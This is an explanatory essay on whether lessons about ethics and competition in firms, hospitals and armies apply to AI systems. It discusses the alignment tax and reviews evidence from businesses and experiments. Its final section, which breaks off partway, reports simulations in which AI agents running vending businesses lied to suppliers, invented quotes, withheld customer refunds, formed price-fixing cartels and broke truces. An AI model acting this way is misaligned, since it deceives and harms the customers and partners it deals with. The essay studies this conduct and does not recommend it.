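# Do lessons about ethics and competition in human organizations apply to AI systems?

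## What is being compared, and how can we tell whether a lesson carries over?

Businesses, professions and armies compete with their rivals, and some of them follow ethical constraints, which are limits they keep on moral grounds even when crossing them would bring an advantage. Researchers have long studied how these constraints hurt and help those who follow them. AI developers now train similar constraints into their systems, which also compete. It is an open question whether the older findings apply to AI systems, because an AI system differs from an organization of people in ways that affect whether honesty is an advantage.

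Two hypothetical firms sell home insurance by telephone. One forbids its staff to lie. The other has no such rule, and its salespeople will tell a caller that a policy covers floods when it does not. Suppose both firms then replace their salespeople with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools and little supervision. The first firm's agent was trained not to lie, and the second firm's agent was trained only to close sales. With either people or AI agents, the honest seller loses some business to the dishonest one, but what it gains from honesty may differ a good deal between the two cases.

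El and Zou (2025) studied the AI side of this comparison in the laboratory. In *Moloch's Bargain*, they optimized language models to win over simulated audiences, and a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Deception appeared even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. These figures don't show how many of the extra sales the deception produced.

### The alignment tax

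AI alignment researchers have their own reason to worry about this kind of contest. In a 2018 interview with the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, described the field's aim as building AI systems that try to do what we want them to do. His later talk *AI alignment landscape* calls this goal intent alignment. It concerns what the system tries to do for its principal, the person or organization it acts for. An intent-aligned assistant does not need moral values of its own, and it can still misread an instruction and buy the wrong thing.

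If researchers learn to build an aligned system but it works less well or costs more than an unaligned one, companies and governments under pressure will tend to use the unaligned one, and the invention will protect few people. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem, then qualified this by saying that without it, impatience for a richer life would still leave a problem perhaps a third as large. Christiano therefore holds that a good alignment method should produce a system about as capable and efficient as the best one anyone could build by any means, and that the share of resources spent on alignment should shrink toward zero as systems grow more powerful.

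The gap between that ideal and reality is called the alignment tax. It is the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Christiano popularized the term. The entry on it at LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all the performance, so the choice is between unaligned AI and no useful AI.

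Christiano sees two responses to the tax. One is to accept it, which can mean persuading individual companies to do so or, as the EA Forum entry on the subject adds, helping whole groups coordinate to accept it together. The other is to reduce it through technical work, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) attempts to do. Its method adds synthetic text to the data on which developers already train their models. This requires no new algorithm and appears to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper argues on commercial grounds that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that is simple to add and barely reduces capability.

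Some evidence suggests that the tax can be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. Developers adopted it widely because it made models more useful. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2022 that such training reduced capability only in their smaller models, those below about 10 billion parameters, and increased it in larger ones. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and the better the safety result, the more general capability the model lost. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which proposes training AI to respect the law, leaves open the empirical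 question of whether this would be a tax or a "subsidy". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "alignment" to mean both doing what the principal intends and following ethical constraints. A reader who commented on *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected that human raters reward helpfulness and harmlessness at the same time. The commenter argued that training for helpfulness alone would probably improve capabilities at least as much, and that users complain about refusals. Intent alignment can conflict with an ethical constraint. If the insurer wants its agent to lie about floods, an intent-aligned agent lies, whereas a rule against lying would require it to go against the insurer's wishes. The commercial success of helpful models is therefore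 weak evidence that honest ones will sell.

### Performance, cost and date

Competitiveness, or how well an actor does against its rivals, has several parts, and a constraint may harm one without affecting the others. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in a post for the research project AI Impacts, distinguished three. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready as soon as they are, or nearly as soon. For the insurance agents, these would be the share of calls that end in a sale, the cost of each call, and the month the insurer can start using the agent.

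Which of them decides the outcome depends on the contest, and Kokotajlo sketched a future for each:

- Date decides if one laboratory's system improves so explosively that its owner gains a decisive lead. A project that finishes 100 days after its rival then loses, even if its system has double the ability and costs half as much.
- Cost and performance decide if billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy across several decades. A few months' delay hardly matters, and the designs with the best mix of quality and price spread.
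- Performance decides if a few powerful factions spend years maneuvering against one another. Each wants the shrewdest AI adviser it can get, at almost any price.

Kokotajlo drew the distinctions while considering a larger version of the two sales agents' problem. At least one unaligned AI will cut ethical corners that aligned ones will not, and gain by it. He thought these gains could plausibly be small, in which case they would decide the outcome only when competition over cost and performance was extremely intense. He ended up hoping for a contest of moderate speed, because a slow one gives corner-cutters time to turn a small advantage into dominance and a very fast one leaves no time to align any AI.

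Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax in nearly the same way in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model underneath it. The alignment steps took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three for later models. Leike also proposed converting lost performance into money. If an aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned model, it uses twice the computing power, a tax of 100%. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can switch suppliers easily. These figures come from a much earlier generation of models, but the method of conversion still works.

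### Model, developer and deployer

In such comparisons, "the AI" can mean the model (the trained system), the developer (the company that trains it), or the deployer (the person or organization that puts it into use). Human firms have levels too. A salesperson can lose a commission by being honest while the employer gains a loyal customer. The model is roughly like the salesperson, and the deployer is roughly like the employer. The developer has no exact human counterpart, but it is something like a combined school and staffing agency that supplies the same graduate to thousands of employers at once.

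The result of the insurance case can differ for the model, the insurer and the developer. If both models handle the same thousand calls, the honest one closes fewer sales, so it loses the comparison between models. The insurer that deploys it may still come out ahead over the year, because fewer customers demand their money back after the first flood. The developer's result depends on its mix of buyers, since some insurers will switch to a supplier whose agent lies and others will pay extra for an agent that helps them avoid lawsuits.

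One case shows how little we can learn about one level from another. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety measures that also blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted. Leike, who describes the case, adds that the products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not explain the result. Even if they do, the loss fell on a developer, and the adoption figures don't show whether a design studio did better or worse for using the more cautious tool.

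### The net handicap

Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor (2008), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens*, asked whether firms can go on sacrificing profit for social ends or whether a competitive market will stop them. The answer depends on a balance. A constrained competitor gives up the options that the rule forbids, and it pays to make sure that its people or machines obey. Against this it may gain trust from customers and partners, loyalty and effort from those who work for it, and freedom from the penalties that catch its rivals. What remains is the net handicap:

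net handicap = (options forgone + compliance cost) − (trust gained + loyalty and effort gained + penalties avoided)

Every term measures a difference from a rival without the constraint, over the same period and at the same level. Fines and damages belong under penalties. The reputational penalty, the business a firm loses because others learn of its misconduct, belongs only under trust, so that it isn't counted twice.

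In an invented example, the honest insurer loses $100,000 a year in sales that a lie would have closed and spends $20,000 on training staff and checking calls. Its honesty brings in $50,000 through renewals and referrals and $25,000 through staff who stay longer and try harder, and saves it $30,000 in refunds and fines. The net handicap is $120,000 − $105,000, or $15,000 a year. If renewals and referrals were worth $70,000, the handicap would be −$5,000, so honesty would be an advantage. Timing matters too, because if none of the renewals and referrals arrive in the first year, the handicap for that year is $65,000, and the firm needs enough money to survive until they do.

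In theory, an ethical commitment can either help or hurt a competitor. Albuquerque and Cabral (2022), in *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility*, built a model in which shareholders commit their firm to a mission beyond its own value, other firms change their behavior in response, and the shareholders end up better off. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a similar balance of costs and benefits for AI. In that model, selection favors full alignment once the rewards for aligned systems cover the cost of aligning them. Without rewards, alignment survives only as a hedge against rare shocks, and the aligned share shrinks as shocks become rarer relative to the cost of alignment. Both results follow from the models' assumptions, and neither model measures how large the costs and benefits are in practice.

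Now suppose that a regulator forbids both insurers to lie and enforces the ban. The ban is a common floor, a minimum standard that binds all competitors, so none is at a disadvantage for keeping it. The rival can no longer take the $100,000 in sales by lying, and it too has to train staff and check calls. If the rule costs both firms the same, neither has a net handicap against the other. Honesty also stops giving either firm an advantage with customers, because both now practice it. A firm with a handicap of $15,000 should therefore welcome the ban, while a firm for which honesty was already worth $5,000 loses that advantage. Both insurers may also sell less than before, since some people bought policies only because someone lied to them.

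A minimum standard has to apply to every serious rival, because even one seller beyond the regulator's reach puts those who comply at a disadvantage again. Similarly, Kokotajlo's *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* argues that safe AI designs with a large competitive penalty could still be useful if campaigners kept unsafe ones from being built or deployed, though this would also be hard.

### When a human finding carries over

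A finding about human organizations applies to AI when the mechanism that produced it among humans is also present in AI. This test is stricter than looking for resemblances, which are a poor guide. For example, corporations and advanced AI systems both pursue goals with greater abilities than one person has, but Yudkowsky has argued that corporations differ from superintelligences in important ways.

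The economist Robert Frank (1996) argued that socially responsible firms can survive competition because they are better than opportunistic rivals at solving commitment problems, situations in which both sides would gain from a promise if one could trust the other to keep it. He expected this advantage to appear with customers, employees and other firms. Customers pay more, or come back, when they believe a seller is honest. People still buy the insurance when an AI agent sells it, so this part can carry over, provided that buyers can find out which agents lie. Employees work harder or accept less pay at a firm they respect. This effect still applies to a developer's human engineers, but not to AI sales agents, which draw no wage. Losing that $25,000 benefit raises the insurer's handicap from $15,000 to $40,000, unless cheaper compliance makes up the difference.

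If the mechanism behind a human finding is missing in AI, the human evidence no longer supports the claim about AI, and someone has to study AI directly. The claim could still be true, because something else may produce the same result. Even when the mechanism is present in AI, it may not be as strong as it is in humans.

Four differences between AI systems and human organizations seem most likely to break or strengthen the mechanisms. Limits may be easier to remove, because fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can erase a habit such as refusing to lie, and anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. AI workers can be copied, along with their honest or dishonest habits. Training a model is expensive, but each further piece of work then costs almost nothing, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) observes. Concern for reputation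 may deter dishonesty less, since a deceived customer may be unable to tell whether the model, its developer or its deployer was at fault. Competition may also move faster, with rivals catching up in months, so constrained systems could lose their market before they benefit from being trusted. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has described this danger as natural selection among AIs.

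## Have ethical limits handicapped firms, professions and armies?

Measuring a net handicap directly would require two competitors that differ only in that one keeps an ethical constraint. Such pairs hardly exist outside invented examples like the two insurers, so researchers have compared the profits of more and less responsible firms, had volunteers compete in experiments, and studied hospitals and wars in which some actors cut corners. On average the handicap looks small, and for firms there may be no handicap or even a slight advantage, but the effect varies widely between settings.

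### Social responsibility and profit

Most of the evidence on firms comes from studies that correlate social performance (such as pollution, treatment of workers, charitable giving and reputation) with financial performance (profit or share returns). *Corporate social and financial performance* (Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes, 2003) pooled 52 of these studies, with 33,878 observations, and found that more responsible firms tended to do better financially. TIAS, a business school, gives the correlation as 0.36 in its 2008 summary of the paper, also titled *Corporate social and financial performance*, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in social performance would then be associated with about 13% of the differences in financial performance. The 0.36 includes an upward correction, because measurement error makes a real relationship look weaker than it is.

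The link was stronger in studies that used accounting profit than in those that used share prices, and stronger when researchers measured social performance by a firm's reputation. The reputation result calls for caution because raters often know that a firm is successful and may judge its conduct more favorably as a result.

Later estimates are lower. *Does It Pay to Be Good... And Does It Matter?* (Joshua Margolis, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and James Walsh, 2009) pooled 251 studies and found an average correlation of 0.13, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation in financial performance. The correlation was even smaller in studies from the most recent decade. Of the many conditions examined, only whether a firm's misdeeds had come to light changed the result much.

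More recent work suggests that the studies' methods account for part of the relationship. *CSR and firm profitability* (2023) found that a study's results depended on its statistical estimator and on whether it took account of firm size, which matters because large firms differ from small ones in their profits and their social programs. *How Does ESG Performance Affect Earnings?*, a thesis at Charles University in Prague, pooled 44 studies, published after 2015, that compared American and European firms' environmental, social and governance scores with their return on assets. After a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, the average relationship was extremely small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Journals may also differ in which results they favor. *Institutional Logics in the Study of Organizations* (2015) sorted 33,878 observations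 by the kind of journal that had published them and concluded that the outlook of each research field had shaped the findings.

Even a reliable positive correlation between responsibility and profit would not show that responsibility raises profit, because profit may lead firms to act responsibly. A firm that has had a good year can afford to give money away, install cleaner equipment and turn down dubious customers. A research brief from Boston College, *Good corporate social performance (CSP) and corporate financial performance (CFP) reinforce each other*, describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each improves the other. If that is right, the correlation overstates what a firm gains by becoming more responsible.

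Survivorship bias also makes the evidence hard to interpret. Suppose ten honest insurers open, three fail because they won't lie, and a researcher later samples the insurers still trading. The researcher sees seven profitable honest firms and misses the three failures, so honesty looks safer than it was. But frauds also collapse and drop out of the sample, which makes dishonesty look safer too. The net bias could go in either direction, and a researcher can correct for it only by following firms from the start.

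A famous study by Robert Eccles, Ioannis Ioannou and George Serafeim followed firms over time and reported in 2014 that "high sustainability" companies had outperformed their counterparts over the long term, in both share returns and accounting profit. Other researchers cite the paper roughly 2,000 times a year. King (2024), in *Do Sustainable Companies Have Better Financial Performance?*, tried to replicate it and judged its evidence too weak to support the claim about performance. In *False claims in a published no corrections no consequences* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, King adds that the published paper describes a method the three researchers did not use. King says they acknowledged this in September 2025 but have not submitted a correction. An Academy of Management notice lists a commentary by the three on King's replication, along with King's response.

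This evidence gives little support to the claim that responsible firms earn more because they are responsible. It also makes a large average cost unlikely, since that should have produced negative correlations, and the pooled results range from zero to slightly positive. Reverse causation could still hide a modest cost. The studies are also only loosely relevant to ethical constraints, because a firm can score well by planting trees and funding scholarships while its sales staff lie to customers.

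### Integrity as employees see it

*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) came closer to measuring a constraint by comparing the values firms advertise with what their employees report. About 70% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 advertised integrity or respect on their websites, but these advertised values had no apparent relationship with performance. The employees' reports came from surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, a consulting firm that ranks workplaces. The surveys covered more than 1,000 US firms, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Strong corporate culture leads to strong performance* (2014). Firms performed better where employees regarded top managers as trustworthy and ethical.

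The contrast makes sense if integrity works by making promises credible. Any firm can put the word "integrity" on its website at no cost, so nobody learns anything from seeing it there. But employees see whether a manager who promised a bonus pays it in a bad year. If they believe the manager will, they have a reason to put in effort that no contract could specify. This loyalty and effort can reduce the net handicap of a constraint, though a firm may have to give up short-term profit to get them.

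The main weakness is that the data are cross-sectional, comparing different firms at one time. Klein (2013) points out in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture* that nobody can tell from such data whether a strong culture causes strong performance or the reverse. Performance could affect culture because a manager at a thriving company has fewer occasions to break a promise. The researchers did try to remove the halo effect, in which success improves employees' opinion of their bosses, and controlled for how each firm was governed. Another weakness is that firms that take part in a ranking of good workplaces are unlikely to be typical.

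### Does competition wear ethics down?

An ethical constraint can be affordable on average and still disappear as competition intensifies. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explained how this could happen even if nobody is especially greedy. Suppose the owners of both insurers would prefer to be honest. One starts lying, which makes each sale quicker and cheaper, and cuts prices. The other has to match the lower prices and earns less. Shleifer treated ethical conduct as a normal good, which people buy more of as their income rises. The honest owner is now poorer and so behaves less ethically, and lying spreads.

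Shleifer applied this reasoning to child labor, bribery, executive pay, the manipulation of reported earnings and the commercial ventures of universities. Bribery shows that competition spreads some kinds of misconduct more than others. An importer who bribes a customs officer to overlook a tariff has lower costs than an honest rival. The importer and the officer both gain, so neither has a reason to tell the police, and other importers must bribe too or lose business. If an official demands a bribe for a permit a firm is already entitled to, the firm's costs rise and it has a motive to complain. Shleifer therefore expected competition among firms to spread the bribes that cheat the treasury. Competition for official posts can spread both kinds, because officials in some countries have to buy their jobs and then earn the money back through bribes.

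Wealthier organizations can keep to ethical limits for longer under competition. Shleifer argued that protests can move a company like Nike, whose brand earns it more than it needs to survive, and that rich universities can resist commercial temptations for longer than poor ones. A small subcontractor that refuses to hire children will probably go bankrupt before customers reward it. Regulation can help, but Shleifer expected it to work less well where the state is weak at enforcing its rules. He was more hopeful about the long run, arguing that competition makes societies richer, and that richer societies pay for more ethical behavior and tend to adopt more inclusive ideas of what is ethical. This argument concerns whole societies over generations, so it doesn't help a firm that closed because it refused to cheat. Shleifer argued from examples and economic theory and did not measure how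 much misconduct competition causes.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) reached a different theoretical result in *The Morality of Markets*. In their model, intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of profitable suppliers who judge their actions by the consequences, but it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and nonprofit organizations. If the model is right, the competitors with the strictest limits may need protection in the market even if competition leaves ordinary firms unchanged.

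Experiments can separate the effect of competition from the effects of wealth and reputation, and the largest set of them found that competition had a small effect. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behavior. Ninety-five teams submitted designs, the organizers drew 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. The organizers then randomly assigned each of 18,123 participants to one of the 45 experiments, and to either its competitive or its non-competitive version. They fixed the plan in advance and reported every result, so no team could withhold a disappointing one.

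The designs differed widely:

- In one, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores for pay. In the competitive version they earned a bonus if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent, and the team measured how much they exaggerated.
- In another, people positioned sliders on a screen, with a £10 prize in the competitive version for the best of 25 players. Afterwards everyone decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.
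- A third design ranked players in groups of four and gave them symbolic medals, then let each player pay a little to raise or lower the others' earnings.

On average, competition made behavior less moral by 0.09 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had competed would have behaved worse about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. Four designs showed a clear negative effect, one showed a clear positive effect, and most showed no clear effect. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in roughly three designs out of ten.

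The study has limits that probably matter for firms. Strangers competed online for small prizes, and nobody's livelihood was at risk. In 19 of the 45 designs, behaving badly could not help anyone win. Those designs tested whether competing makes people less moral in general, whereas a firm that cuts corners does so to win. The researchers found no clear difference between these designs and the other 26, in which bad behavior could affect the outcome, but with so few designs they could easily have missed one. Uneven dropout in four experiments may also have inflated the average slightly.

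Results from one of the 45 teams, described in The Conversation (2023), may help explain why the effect is so uneven. Its participants competed in a number-guessing game, and only the losers became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations. The analysis was exploratory and nobody had yet repeated it, but the result fits Shleifer's argument that competitors abandon ethics when they become poorer.

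### Transplant centers and their waiting lists

Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, found a case in which doctors and hospitals resisted competitive pressure no better than firms do, even though doctors work under professional codes and many hospitals are nonprofit. Until March 2002, American patients in intensive care went ahead of everyone else on their area's waiting list for a liver. A transplant center could therefore move patients up the list by admitting them to intensive care, whether or not they needed it. Reporters learned that some supposedly critical patients of the University of Illinois spent weekends at home, and that one had been out at a restaurant when a liver became available. The university eventually paid a $2 million fine.

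In March 2002 the national organ-sharing network changed the rule so that a patient's place on the waiting list depended on a severity score calculated from three blood tests, and no longer on whether the patient was in intensive care. Snyder compared the year before the change with the year after it in 50 areas, 23 of which had only one transplant center. If centers had been admitting patients to intensive care purely for medical reasons, the new rule should have made little difference to admissions.

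| | Year before the reform | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who came from intensive care, areas with one center | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Recipients who came from intensive care, areas with several centers | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average severity score of those recipients, areas with one center | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average severity score of those recipients, areas with several centers | 26.0 | 31.3 |

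The share of recipients coming from intensive care fell by almost half where centers had local rivals, and much less where they had none. Each additional center in an area was associated with a further drop of about 3.6 percentage points. The severity scores support the same reading, because centers with rivals were putting healthier patients into intensive care before the reform and stopped afterwards. Patients across the country were getting sicker over these two years, so a fall in medical need can't explain the change.

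The gaming had surprisingly little effect on who received a liver. After the reform, the average severity of illness among all transplant patients changed about as much in areas with many centers as in areas with few. Snyder concluded that rival centers had each pushed their own sickest patients forward, so their efforts cancelled out and the sickest still came first. The centers wasted intensive care beds and gained nothing as a group. But if one center alone had refused to take part, other centers' patients would have moved ahead of its own. That disadvantage existed only because its rivals gamed the list, and the new rule removed it by making the trick useless to everyone.

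Snyder warned against treating the results as proof that competition causes gaming, because areas with many centers may differ in other ways, and adjusting for such differences weakened the results on severity scores. We also can't tell from the study how many livers an honest center lost. Other studies found similar patterns. Dennis Scanlon and colleagues, whose study of heart transplants Snyder reviews, found that areas with more centers listed more patients in the most urgent category until a 1999 reform made that category less subjective. *Rationing through Classification*, a more recent paper on how to set transplant priorities, also reports a strong link with the number of competing centers. Outside medicine the results are mixed. Snyder's review also cites a study of Chinese manufacturers that found more tax avoidance where competition was stronger, and a survey of salespeople that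 found no significant connection between competition and ethics.

### Armies and civilians

An army that refuses to harm civilians gives up some targets and some methods of frightening its enemies. Whether this handicaps the army depends on how civilians respond to being harmed, since they may submit or turn to the other side.

Indiscriminate Russian shelling seems to have made Chechen villagers submit, at least for a time. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) compared villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that were not shelled. Much of the fire was close to random, so the shelled villages were not simply the most hostile ones. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others, whereas most earlier writers had expected shelling to provoke more attacks. But the study covers one war and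 a short period after each bombardment, and fewer attacks from a village do not show that its people had accepted Russian rule.

Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas (2011) found the opposite in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*. They used records of which side controlled each South Vietnamese hamlet at several dates and found that bombing shifted control toward the Viet Cong insurgents. American aircraft bombed places where the insurgents were already strong, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. They corrected for this by matching similar hamlets and by other statistical methods, which work only if they account for why planes bombed one hamlet and not another. One explanation is that bombs hit friendly and hostile hamlets alike, so villagers couldn't make themselves safer by helping the government and had little reason to help it.

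The two studies measured different outcomes, attacks in one and territorial control in the other, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But together they rule out the claim that brutality always works or always backfires.

*Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes, 2006) found that in wars between states since 1816, governments tended to target civilians when they were stuck in long and costly wars of attrition or wanted to annex the enemy's land. Democracies did it too. Because governments target civilians in these particular circumstances, it is hard to judge whether the tactic works by counting victories. States that turn to it out of desperation were already doing badly, so it may look less effective than it is, while a state strong enough to seize territory might have won anyway. As with firms and the players of the guessing game, many of these governments broke ethical limits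 when they feared they were losing.

### What decides the size of the handicap

Four conditions seem to explain much of the variation. No study has varied all four at once, so their relative weight is unknown.

Whether an ethical limit handicaps a competitor depends partly on who sees misconduct. Revealed misdeeds were the exception in the meta-analysis by Margolis and colleagues, and the bribes that spread most easily are those that neither party wants to report. A constrained competitor earns trust and avoids penalties only if customers, regulators or partners can tell it from its rivals. If they can't, it bears the full burden of the constraint and gets nothing from them in return.

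Misconduct usually also needs cooperation from people inside and around an organization. Employees who trust their managers appear to work better for them, and South Vietnamese villagers could help either army. But people don't always cooperate with the ethical side. The doctors and nurses who filled intensive care beds with healthier patients may have felt loyal to those patients. Misconduct is harder when insiders object to it than when they see it as part of the job.

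The effect of an ethical limit also depends on whether rivals face the same rule. The transplant reform is the clearest evidence, because the gaming largely stopped while the hospitals, the doctors and the shortage of livers stayed the same. A rule is less effective when rivals can evade it, and Shleifer doubted that governments could suppress profitable misconduct where enforcement was weak.

The last condition is how long the actor can wait. A lie can close a sale immediately, while trust takes time to build, so the handicap is largest early on, as with the honest insurer before renewals and referrals arrive. Rich firms, well-endowed universities and armies that are not losing can wait for the benefits. Competitors close to failure often can't, even when the benefits would eventually have made up for the early losses.

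## Do AI systems that break the rules do better in tests?

Researchers can make comparisons with AI that were rarely possible with firms. They can run the same model through the same simulated market several times, or train a model to sell and compare it with an untrained copy. The results so far don't consistently favor rule-breakers. Lying often gets a better price in a single deal. But in the best-known business simulation, the highest earner as of September 2026 never lied, and the models that lied finished anywhere from second place to well behind the leaders.

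### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation by Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, some simulated and some real. A model receives $500 and a vending machine, and must earn as much as possible over a simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try bait-and-switch tricks, reliable ones can go out of business, and customers write to demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model is told that only its final bank balance counts.

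Vending-Bench Arena adds rivals by having several models run machines at the same location. The models can email, trade with and pay one another, but each gets its own score. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, the agents know that their rivals are AI systems but see them only under human pseudonyms. The agents can also report one another to management. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every report drew the same automated reply and no action followed.

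In this market, an ethical constraint has all its usual drawbacks but almost none of its usual benefits. An honest model gives up options, but Andon Labs doesn't include the seller's reputation in its list of influences on sales (price, season, weather and day of the week), and nobody fines a dishonest model. If honesty seriously handicaps AI sellers, the handicap should be visible here.

### Earnings and conduct

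Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Below are the average balances of eight models playing alone, with the conduct Andon Labs observed in their solo or Arena runs.

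| Model | Balance after a year alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier quotes, ignored refund requests, joined cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented supplier quotes, paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
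| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, withheld refunds, organized a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices, paid refunds |

The two models that dealt honestly with suppliers came first and last. Each average comes from only five or six runs, and the published error margins are mostly between $1,000 and $2,100, so small differences between averages mean little.

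Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led the ranking when Andon Labs tested it, and its lies helped it in some deals. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it was also buying from that supplier's rivals. The supplier cut its price by 40%. In its review of the year, the model listed refunds it had not paid among its successes, and in the Arena it recruited all three competitors into a price-fixing cartel.

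Its successor, Opus 4.7, also invented quotes, and paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cited real prices and refunded everyone, though it took part in some price cartels. Playing alone, Opus 4.7 earned about 45% more than GPT-5.5, but when the two met in the Arena, GPT-5.5 made more money. Cheating suppliers and customers should earn about as much with rivals present as without them, so GPT-5.5's other skills, probably including pricing against a competitor, must have outweighed Opus 4.7's gains from cheating.

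Claude Fable 5 also broke rules, and it finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which Fable 5 was the only model to start a price-fixing scheme. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to fix prices, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing distributor, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so it could control the rival's prices.

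GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the Arena with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, third with about $3,200. Andon Labs also describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the winner in its account of the refunds. GPT-5.6 Sol refunded customers $655 over six Arena runs, while Opus 5 refunded $8.54. News reports disagree about whether Opus 5 won. TechFeed relays a headline saying that it colluded "to win", and TechRepublic presented its $11,182 as the result of competition among vending machines, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as Opus 5's average in the solo test.

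GPT-5.6 Sol won those runs, slightly ahead of Opus 5, and broke far fewer truces. Opus 5 broke 11, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. In one case, Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both undercut Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol also proposed that nobody sell a certain drink for less than $2.15, then priced its own at $2.14.

Opus 5 earned little extra by refusing refunds. Andon Labs estimated the gain at no more than about $424 a run, well below the $2,094 error margin on the model's solo average. A real shop could easily lose that much if dissatisfied customers stopped coming back, but the simulation gives the model little reason to expect this. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty.

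OpenAI's next generation comes closest to a matched comparison, because it includes an honest model and a lying one released at about the same time. GPT-6 Astra never lied and averaged $1,087 more than GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. That gap is about as large as Astra's error margin. Astra also costs $810 in fees to run for a simulated year, compared with $104 for Sol. Subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead to about $380, which makes the two nearly equal in profit, although the difference in fees may have nothing to do with honesty.

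Some comparisons between successive models suggest that good behavior is a handicap. GPT-6 Sol earned one and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and treated suppliers worse. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 ($9,235, down from $11,182) and behaved better in one respect. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. But the earnings figures come from the solo test, where a model has no rivals to collude with, so refusing to collude can't have caused the drop.

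### Why a better-behaved model earned less

In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench: Better Alignment, Worse Performance* (2026), Andon Labs found none of the lying or power-seeking seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. It earned much less than earlier Opus and Sonnet models and lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. Many readers will take this as a measurement of the alignment tax.

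Most of the failures that Andon Labs describes have little to do with ethics:

- Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers roughly thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership".
- It often left its machine mostly empty.
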